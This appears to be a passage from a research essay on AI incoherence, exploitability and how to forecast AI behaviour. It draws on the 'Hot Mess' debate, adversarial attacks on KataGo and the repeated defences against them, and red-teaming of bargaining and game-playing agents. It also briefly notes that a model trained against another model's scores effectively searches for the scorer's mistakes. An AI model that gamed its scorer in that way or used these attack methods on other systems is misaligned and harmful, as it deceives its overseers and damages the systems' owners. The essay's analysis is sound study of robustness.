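*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting, and that the "Hot Mess" paper and its publicity confuse it with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model can make almost no errors and still count as highly incoherent. The agent that orders 99 or 101 boxes has an error-incoherence of 100%, although a shopkeeper would be happy with its orders. In response, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion, suggested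 the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency", and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

Another objection is that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems reliably over long periods, and that such systems will have to be coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that companies are trying to reduce total error and do little to influence how it divides into bias and variance. He expects models to get better at doing what developers trained them to do, and is asking what their remaining failures will look like. Both sides could be right, since a model whose errors fell from 500 to 1 would be far more dependable even if variance's share rose from 20% to 100%.

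*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion, because a plausible explanation unrelated to the particular models would fit the results equally well. For example, anyone who doesn't know the answer to a hard question may guess, and guesses vary. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but a model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is less sure. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes, which would need different remedies.

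These objections seem to me to weaken the forecast about advanced AI much more than they weaken the measurements. The models did become less consistent across attempts as their reasoning and action sequences grew longer. But it doesn't follow that they were pursuing no goal, or that someone could have found a money pump.

### What longer runs would have to test

Software repair is the closest of these tasks to independent work, since the model must use tools and take many actions before anyone checks the result. Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a project's tests the repaired code passed on each attempt. Of the models they compared, o3-mini was the most consistent at first, but its error-incoherence rose fastest as the number of actions increased. Models might therefore rank differently by consistency on long tasks than on short ones.

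But a long task isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one, and developers train models extensively on software. To test whether an agent running a shop stays consistent when a supplier disappears or customers change their habits, researchers would need to run it many times from the same starting point, with and without the disruption. They can do this in a simulation but not in a real shop, where each month happens only once. They would also need a standard for what the agent should have done, because bias is measured relative to a target. *From drift to hot mess failures* proposes measuring the variation between runs directly in long tasks where models use tools.

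Such a measurement would matter to opponents as well as owners, because an opponent may be able to profit from erratic behaviour he can't predict. Suppose an agent is equally likely to quote $40 or $60 for something worth $50. A buyer who must commit before hearing the quote breaks even on average. A buyer who can hear the quote first, and start a new session if he doesn't like it, will get the $40 price after an average of two requests. The owner can also ask repeatedly, but would do so to average out the variation.

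## Does being exploited make a system more coherent?

If buyers kept restarting sessions until they got the $40 price, the agent's owner might notice the losses and make it quote $50 every time. By exploiting the flaw, the buyers would have caused the owner to fix it. If this happened routinely, competition among AI systems might lead to the correction of even flaws that no person can find, because the systems that exploited those flaws would also reveal them.

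### Three routes to repair

Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay describes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could change behaviour. An agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may design or select for coherence, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the $5 one. If the assistant wants only a good membership and more money for its user, it is wasting a dollar a week, and both the assistant and its makers have a reason to change its behaviour.

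To become more coherent, an exploited system also needs some way of noticing the waste, caring about it and making changes. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still give inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox, although computers have sometimes quickly managed what took evolution far longer.

In the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for a system that already cares about something. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody can yet identify a real system's preferences independently of its behaviour. Ngo's objection matters less for exploitation, because an owner can see money leaving an account without a theory of the assistant's preferences.

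Competition can make a population more coherent without improving any of its members. If an exploitable trading system loses all its money and its owner shuts it down, the population's average coherence rises only because that system is gone.

### Training alone and training among rivals

In *Agency and Coherence*, David Udell imagines a population of self-copying agents with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into another and eventually back into the first. Agents that never undo their own work reach useful situations more reliably and leave more copies. At this stage, incoherent agents, like the system that chose between three ports, lose out only when their surroundings happen to present the wrong situations. Once coherent agents are common, they have a reason to seek out incoherent ones and take their resources.

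Udell speculates that machine-learning models face less pressure to become coherent than they would among agents trying to exploit them, because developers mostly train each model alone. He allows that even this weaker pressure could add up over enough training.

A commenter replied that coherence also has to take few resources. Suppose a careful agent takes one second per step and never makes a mistake, while a hasty one takes 0.99 seconds and makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The hasty agent wins any race in which it makes no mistakes. Its chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake is 0.99<sup>68</sup>, or about 50.5%, so it is more likely to win races of up to 68 steps. The commenter added that this changes once a coherent agent can exploit the mistakes, but such an agent has to emerge first.

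Researchers already build systems to exploit others. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that uses the history of a session to work out how to exploit a flawed opponent. Its training included games against weak, hand-written programs. The exploiter could improve through training, but these opponents could not, because nothing in the set-up changed their play in response to losses.

### Three repairs to a Go program

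KataGo is a good test of whether exposing a flaw leads to its repair. The loop attack revealed a definite flaw, the program's developer knew about it, and the rules of Go limit an attacker's moves. Since the flaw doesn't involve circular preferences, the case tests exploitability more than coherence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences and trained new attackers against each.

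David Wu, KataGo's developer, had already introduced the simplest defence. From December 2022, he started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when researchers trained the attacker further, it began to win again. One new attacker used a trick that did not involve loops. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position, which KataGo had trained under, then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

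In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of the new attacks. The newer loop attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the two-stone attacker's fell from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older loop attacker for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). This was less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 version of KataGo, which the retrained attacker beat 75% of the time.

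Tseng and colleagues also ran an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained a version of KataGo partly against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its current attacker when using moderate search. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but it lost most games to the last one, which no defender had trained against.

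The remaining defence was to change the network's design, and the resulting transformer program also lost to the loop attack. The table shows attackers' results against the defended programs, none of which had trained against the attacker listed. A visit is one step of search before a move. The compute figures include the compute used for any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defended program | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
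|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Newcomer A | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Newcomer B | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
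| Transformer | Loop | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The transformer's figure is high because the researchers trained it only briefly. Training the transformer took 563 GPU-days, and adapting the existing attacker to beat it took about 410.

The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten undefended KataGo 97% of the time, the two newcomers almost never beat the program that had been through nine rounds. They had trained without access to its earlier versions. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so the program could still be exploited at high search.

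The nine rounds also seem to have reduced the program's general strength. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games. A developer who selected programs by their results against ordinary opponents would therefore have rejected the hardened version.

### Why the repairs did not generalise

A person who understands one loop attack can defend against nearly all of them by capturing the attacker's small group inside the loop before the attacker captures the loop. KataGo did not learn a defence this general. Over the nine rounds, the attackers varied the size and position of the loop and the shape of the group inside it. These differences are subtle to people and make the defence no harder for them, but they were enough to make the attack work again on KataGo.

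Wu suspects that KataGo uses a shortcut instead of the general rule. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he estimated that the shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so ordinary practice does little to push KataGo toward the general rule.

The attackers didn't supply the missing variety either. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggested that any one attacker probably finds one or two flaws somewhat arbitrarily and then concentrates on them. For instance, the loop attacker trained against the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape inside the loop every time. A defender that trains against such an attacker may play many games but encounter very few kinds of loop, and it can win by recognising those few.

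A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared patching KataGo to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. The nine rounds suggest a slightly better outcome, because the final defender could still beat the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues think this is because its training data kept games from every earlier round. Each repair lasted but covered only a small part of the flaw.

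### Three yardsticks of robustness

How far the repairs succeeded depends on what we measure. Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways:

- Human robustness: an all-knowing observer may hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program is robust if there are no moves at which this person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.
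- Training-compute robustness: the least compute anyone needs to train an attacker that beats the program at a chosen rate, without using more computation per move than the program does.
- Inference-compute robustness: how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve as it gets more time to think.

None of the defended programs was human-robust, because an amateur could avoid their fatal blunders almost every time. The amateur doesn't have to know when a blunder is coming, since the observer chooses the moment. A program can therefore fail this test even if people cannot predict its errors.

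Experiments can give only an upper limit for training-compute robustness, because somebody might find an attack that takes less compute. If the attacker needs to win half its games, the limit is at most the compute used to train the program, since an equally strong copy would win half. When the program that had been through nine rounds played with 512 visits, newcomer A lowered the limit to 5% of the program's training compute.

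Tseng and colleagues tested whether extra thinking time helps enough by comparing each attacker with a copy of the defended program whose search stayed fixed. The program needed more extra search to beat the strongest loop attackers than to beat its own copy, so it used the extra time poorly against them. It did much better against the two-stone trick and newcomer A. The program hardened over nine rounds could therefore overcome newcomer A by thinking longer, even though that attacker took little compute to train and won by exploiting blunders that an amateur would avoid.

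### Do more varied opponents help?

If the repairs failed because the attackers were too alike, training against more varied opponents should work better. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) using Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote the programs and repeatedly edited them, and the researchers kept the edits that worked.

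Programs evolved separately to beat each of 294 human-written ones could together beat or tie with 96.3% of those opponents, but a single evolved program managed only 27.9% on average. When each new program instead had to beat its predecessors, later programs did better against human-written ones they had never met. Using up to ten predecessors instead of one also cut the number of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 77%. This shows that training against more past opponents can reduce cycling, although these are cycles among programs, not circular preferences within one agent.

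This supports Udell's expectation about training among rivals. But Kumar and colleagues measured generality against human-written programs, which nobody had designed to exploit the evolved ones. A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new agent to exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. Almost all the agents trained for two-player fights were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, as Udell would predict. Yet a new exploiter won about 94% of the time against an agent trained in a league (a population of varied opponents).

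*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) also found mixed results when language models evolved strategies for a competitive game. One method overfitted to its training opponents. Another won more than 70% of its games against eight of ten opponents, at least three of which it had not met in training.

Training can correct some flaws in language-model agents that bargain, such as revealing a budget when a seller asks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, rewarded models for advancing their owner's task and penalised them for private information that an opposing model could infer from their replies. In single exchanges, this reduced leakage from their larger models by 31 to 44 percentage points. The opposing model stayed fixed throughout, so the result doesn't show how much the agents would leak to a new model trained to extract the same information.

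The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary sellers could also handle some hostile ones. Against sellers who begged for a higher price, it earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. Against sellers who insulted and threatened it, it earned 0.50, compared with 0.13 for GPT-5.4. But these sellers followed fixed instructions and hadn't searched for the buyer's particular weaknesses.

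Two other projects came closer to a continuing contest. *Profit is the Red Team* hardened its agents with written rules drawn from their worst losses. It reports preliminary evidence that most held up when the opponent searched again, though a minority needed further rounds. Working at a much larger scale, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that training attacking and defending models together made the defenders more robust in unfamiliar tests. They also found that varied opponents helped, but they consider the problem far from solved.

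These results suggest that exploitation pushes systems towards fewer exploitable errors, but they don't suggest that it will remove the flaws that remain. Newly trained specialists still beat the league-trained fighter and all three kinds of defended Go program.

### When repair should outrun discovery

Whether a system gets safer over time depends partly on how many separate fixes it needs. Suppose a flaw has 100 variants, rivals take a month to find each one, and the developer takes a week to fix it. If each fix covers only one variant, the system will be exploitable for one week in every month for more than eight years, whereas a single fix that covers them all would limit this to one week in total.

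*Adversarial policies in Go* describes a hard-coded rule against early passing. The rule was a general repair because it blocks that exploit however the attacker sets it up. Nobody has found an equally simple rule for loops.

Some Dutch books may be easier to eliminate than loops. If an agent adjusts its probabilities for a short list of events until they are coherent, it eliminates every Dutch book on those events at once. This repair covers only those events, and the agent may still contradict itself in another conversation. A repair can also stop a loss without correcting its cause. For instance, the passing rule does not improve KataGo's judgement of the position.

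Guaranteed losses are also easier to detect. After three transactions, the gym assistant's accounts show that it is paying more for no improvement. The agent in the rainy town loses an average of 20 cents a day, but on any one day it gains or loses 50 cents. Its owner would need about three weeks of results before the average loss was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out bad luck. Poor bargains can be even harder to notice. Anthropic's employees rated the deals made by weaker agents as just as fair as those made by stronger ones. Exploitation should therefore remove money pumps sooner than bad forecasts or weak bargaining.

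Once somebody has found a flaw, fixing that particular version of it may take much less compute than finding it did. Over the nine rounds in Go, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days spent training the defenders. A developer whose rivals are already searching for flaws doesn't have to spend its own compute on the search, provided that it sees what they find.

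Real exploiters have a strong incentive to hide the flaws they find. Tseng and colleagues told Wu about their attacks, and he trained KataGo on the positions. A trader who discovered a similar flaw would probably use it sparingly, so that the losses looked like bad luck. An exploiter who needed the flaw only once would leave the developer with a single example, and KataGo's history suggests that even many similar examples may not be enough to fix a flaw.

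The losses must also reach somebody who can change the system. When a weak agent overpays for a second-hand item, its user bears the cost, and the company that trained the agent may never find out. If users can't tell which agents bargain badly, they won't switch to better ones, so the company won't lose customers either. By contrast, a firm that trains its own trading system sees every loss in its own accounts.

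Even a developer who bears the losses has to weigh them against the drawbacks of the repair. Suppose the hardened Go program and the original entered a tournament where few opponents used the loop attack. The original would probably do better, and competition would favour the more exploitable program. The hardened version would do better only if the attack became common enough to outweigh its weaker play in ordinary games.

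The Go experiments put the defender at a disadvantage in one respect, because each attacker trained against a fixed program. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning. These would help if the attacker practised on the live program, but if it practised on a private copy, the defender could start learning only after its first losses.

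## Which observer should a forecast use?

A developer choosing between the hardened Go program and the original needs to know who else has entered the tournament. Forecasters of AI behaviour face a similar choice, because a system can be hard for one set of opponents to exploit and easy for another. They ask at least four different questions, and each needs its own observer:

| What we want to forecast | Observer to use | Evidence needed | Typical mistake |
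|---|---|---|---|
| What an unaided person can predict about a system's choices | A person without AI help, of stated expertise | Predictions written down before the system acts, in the same domain | Inferring from people's failure that the system has no flaws |
| How the system will fare against people equipped with AI | People with the tools available on a stated date | Attempts by such people within a fixed budget, repeated as tools improve | Relying on old results from people working alone |
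| How it will fare against other AI systems | The best specialist a rival could afford to train, with stated access to the system | Opponents trained against a copy, and what they cost to train | Relying on results against strong general opponents |
| How it will behave in rare conditions | A tester who can set the conditions | Repeated runs in altered conditions, and an estimate of how often such conditions arise | Assuming that failures will be as rare as they were in ordinary tests |

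Yudkowsky's argument concerns only what people can predict. A forecast that uses a different observer may well give a different answer, for instance if Bales is right that advanced AI may become immune mainly to the kinds of exploitation people are capable of.

### What an unaided person can predict

The human benchmark is most useful for checking the scenarios people write about AI. Suppose an analyst writes one in which a very capable system runs a factory and keeps ordering steel from a supplier that everyone knows is about to close. The system would have to miss something that the analyst noticed in a few minutes. Unless she can explain why it would miss this, the scenario is a poor forecast.

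An observer can test whether a system is efficient relative to her. Suppose she thinks its estimates of building costs would be more accurate if she raised them by a tenth. She writes this down, waits for the next 50 buildings, and checks whether the raised estimates were closer to the actual costs. If they were, she has probably found a predictable error. If they weren't, the system may still be wrong about most of the buildings, but she hasn't shown that she knows in which direction. She has to choose the correction beforehand, because almost any 50 estimates will show some pattern afterwards.

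### Does much depend on being smarter in every way?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to the weight that Arbital puts on efficiency. He took epistemic efficiency relative to people to mean roughly being "smarter in every way", and said that few arguments about superintelligence rest on it. People usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans only in some ways. He didn't think the safety problem or the economic value of AI changes in kind when a system becomes epistemically efficient. He thought the only thing that does change at that point is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

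Christiano was responding to the claim that companies are not superintelligences because outsiders can often see how a company could do better. He agreed that companies are inefficient in this sense but thought it mattered little to the comparison with AI. He thought efficiency was sufficient for many interesting outcomes but necessary for almost none of them. He added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and that he was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate as a first step.

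Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible in a system with enough raw cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs are understandable precedents. He also valued the assumption of efficiency as a short answer to people who predict that a powerful AI will follow a plan they could improve on themselves. But he conceded that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires.

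Applying efficiency one domain at a time, as Arbital's definition allows, resolves much of this disagreement. Suppose an AI drafts contracts better than any lawyer but reads maps badly. Nobody should forecast that it will overlook an obvious loophole, but a van driver could correctly forecast that it will send him to the wrong side of a river. Yudkowsky's reply is right about the contracts, and Christiano is right to object to anyone who won't take the system seriously until it can read maps.

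Exploitation complicates this, because an opponent may be able to choose the domain. Someone who can't out-negotiate the system could propose a contract whose value depends on a map.

### Where the models of late 2026 stand

On questions about world events, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots trailed by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points.

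The professionals may be able to predict the bots' errors even if the two are equally accurate. Suppose a professional and a bot estimate the same quantities, each with an average squared error of 100. If their errors are independent, averaging the two estimates reduces the average squared error to 50. The professional can improve on the bot's estimates by moving them towards her own, so she can predict the direction of its errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the average squared error only to 95, and she can predict very little of the bot's error.

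People and models seem to share many biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the patterns of bias in language models' forecasts and in human forecasts from before ChatGPT. The paper concludes that the models inherited these biases from the media and public discussion that also shaped human forecasters. Someone who shares a bias with a model will have trouble noticing it, but an observer who recorded which kinds of question both got wrong might be able to predict the errors of both.

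In other domains, people without special training have easily predicted models' errors. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), Zhang, Tao and colleagues tested models on tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting the fields in an aerial photograph or following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and failed every item in 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. These results date from July, and newer models may have improved.

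Zhang and colleagues also describe a typical error, in which the models count five or six items out of ten and then stop. If an agent billed customers by counting crates in a photograph, a customer who knew about this error could order ten crates and expect to pay for fewer. Customers could notice the error by checking their bills, without knowing anything about machine learning.

Models also make predictable errors in understanding what people mean. *VakyArth* (2026) tested four models on uses of Indian languages in which the speaker's meaning differs from the literal one. When a model answered wrongly and one of the options was clearly the literal reading, it picked that option 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. A fluent speaker could often guess the mistake in advance. In another part of the test, all four models failed the same 24.7% of items, so an opponent who found a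 misleading phrase might be able to use it against several systems.

Experts can sometimes tell where a model will go wrong better than the model can. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on experiments that human experts had judged more predictable, but the models' confidence did not separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The short proof in the comments on Arbital assumed that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, a condition these models did not meet.

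The newest models can also fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the results, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But recognising that finished work isn't good enough is easier than predicting what will be wrong with it, and Epoch's staff would have to predict the flaws to show that the models are inefficient relative to them.

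### When errors are common but hard to predict

People may be unable to predict a system's errors even when it makes many. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which a model answers one question correctly and then confidently gets a similar one wrong. Small changes in wording or format can change the result in ways users find hard to foresee. Judged only by whether people can predict particular errors, such a model could look as efficient as one that rarely makes mistakes.

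Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people decide what to trust a model with. They collected 18,972 judgements in which people estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and estimated again. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people became overconfident after seeing a few answers.

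One of their examples compares two imaginary models. Model A can do only arithmetic, while Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users see B solve some hard problems and trust it with all of mathematics, but they trust A only with arithmetic. If they give B equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong. A makes no mistakes on the questions it receives, even though B can answer everything A can.

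A forecaster who can't predict a system's errors should still find out how often it makes them, because they harm the system's owner whether or not they are predictable.

### People equipped with AI

"Relative to humans" isn't a fixed standard, because people now work with AI tools. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Professionals who match today's bots may be using AI themselves, so their scores don't necessarily show what people could do alone.

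Computer security shows how quickly the standard can move. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and break in. These agents work faster than unaided people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts, and cost little to run. But the agency found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools did not let attackers do anything a typical attacker could not already do.

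AI made existing attack methods cheap enough to use everywhere, so attackers didn't need new ones. Suppose a company has left a password in a forgotten file, and a thief could make $500 by finding it. The search probably isn't worth the trouble if it takes a person a week, but it is if an AI agent can do it for $20. The company's system has then become exploitable in practice, even though it hasn't changed. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, made a similar point about weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

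The targets were computer networks, not AI systems with inconsistent preferences, so the report is not evidence about coherence. But it does show how little we can infer from people not having exploited a flaw. They may have been unable to find it, or they may not have thought it worth looking for. In the second case, cheap AI tools would make the search worthwhile even if they were no cleverer than a person.

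Some tools may do more than speed up familiar methods. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the institute had planted no flaw. People using such models could be much stronger observers than the attackers in the November report.

AI help doesn't always make people better observers, however. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* warns that a forecaster who consults a model may find that it confirms a bias they share instead of correcting it. And if a person used one copy of a model to look for mistakes in another, both copies might overlook the same ones, as KataGo did when it played against itself. To describe an AI-equipped person, we have to say which tools they have and how those tools differ from the target.

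A forecast about such people also needs a date. Somebody could test the claim that no security team with $10,000 and the models available in December 2026 will get this agent to overpay by more than 5%. If a team tried and failed that December, the result would be much weaker evidence about the following December. Attackers and defenders will both have better tools by then, but one side may improve more than the other. Martin reports a warning from David Chismon of the NCSC that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

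### Other AI systems and narrow specialists

A general increase in capability may not make systems much harder for other machines to exploit. The research nonprofit FAR.AI argued this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), written in part by members of the team that attacked KataGo. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It expected progress in machine learning to improve attacks as well as defences, which might leave the balance between them much the same. Human intelligence hasn't made people immune to manipulation either, since some still fall victim to cults.

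The essay also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Once AI systems control a large share of the economy, companies and governments will have much more reason to pay for defences, and AI could do some of the research. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for a long time, but an encryption standard adopted in 2001 was still believed to be secure in practice when the essay appeared. People defending AI systems might likewise discover a method that is hard to find but extremely hard to defeat. FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that developers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

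These are subjective estimates from more than three years ago. The essay's general argument still gives forecasters a reason not to assume that a system that out-thinks people will also be safe from a machine that has studied it. But to estimate how much compute an attack will take, forecasters need experiments like those on KataGo, in which the researchers recorded each attacker's compute use.

Forecasts also need to specify the attacker's access. FAR.AI distinguishes attackers who have only a general idea of how the target works, those who can send it queries, and those who have its full code and weights (the numbers set by training). Without details like these, a forecast such as "Another AI will beat this system" could hardly turn out false. A more testable forecast would be "A specialist trained on a copy, with a tenth of the system's training compute, will win half its games."

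An AI system can also become an opponent without anyone intending it. Developers often train a model by having another model score its answers. Training rewards any answer that the scorer overrates, so it amounts to a search for the scorer's mistakes. Over millions of attempts, the model being trained could find mistakes that an engineer who reads a sample of scores may miss. A forecast of whether the scorer will remain reliable should therefore use the model being trained as the observer.

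### Rare conditions

A forecaster has to ask who or what brings about the rare conditions that trigger a flaw, even if no opponent is involved. Weather or supply problems occur at their own rate, and users may create the conditions by accident. An opponent who knows about the flaw can create them at will.

Vafa and colleagues' findings suggest how users could do this. Suppose a system fails on 1% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. At first only 5% of its tasks are unfamiliar, so its overall failure rate is about 3%. This early success leads users to give it more varied work until 30% of its tasks are unfamiliar, and its failure rate rises to nearly 13% even though the system hasn't changed.

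The software around a model can make just as much difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Someone who had tested the model only with OpenAI's software would have greatly overestimated its score with the organisers'. For a forecaster, new software is therefore an unusual condition, even if the tasks stay the same.

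For a forecast, a tester who can set the conditions is a better observer than a person who watches the system at work, because the watcher may wait years for the situation that matters. But the forecast also depends on how often that situation occurs. If a system fails in 20% of simulated supplier bankruptcies, its owner still needs to know how often suppliers go bankrupt.

### Why not assume the strongest possible opponent?

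Some possible opponent could exploit nearly any system, so a forecaster can't avoid choosing an observer by asking whether such an opponent exists. Any agent with limited computing power that bets on mathematics will be unsure about some theorem, and some possible opponent has already proved it. This is true of a student, a current language model and a superintelligence, so we can't use this test to predict which of them is more likely to lose money.

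Some agents in very simple domains do pass. FAR.AI's essay notes that a program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by checking every line of play, and suggests that researchers might be able to put a firm limit on how much a poker program can lose. But checking every possibility takes far too much computation in most games, let alone in business or politics.

The benchmark is more informative if we ask how much the worst opponent could take. The essay counts the problem as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an opponent could always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. An agent that the worst opponent can exploit could therefore still be safe enough to use. An owner can sometimes limit the loss directly. For example, an agent with a spending cap of $500 a day can't spend more than that in a day, however clever the seller is.

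A cap like this is useful for deciding whether to run the agent at all, but it is a poor forecast because the loss could be anything from nothing to $500 a day. To narrow that range, we have to consider which opponents are likely to exist and what an attack would cost them. Suppose a flaw would earn an attacker $20,000 before the owner noticed and fixed it. People working alone would need $50,000 worth of time to find it. A specialist AI could find it for $3,000 with a copy of the agent, but would need $100,000 without one. The agent is probably safe until somebody steals a copy or the cost of searching falls, so its owner would do better to guard against theft than to worry about an all-knowing opponent that may never exist.
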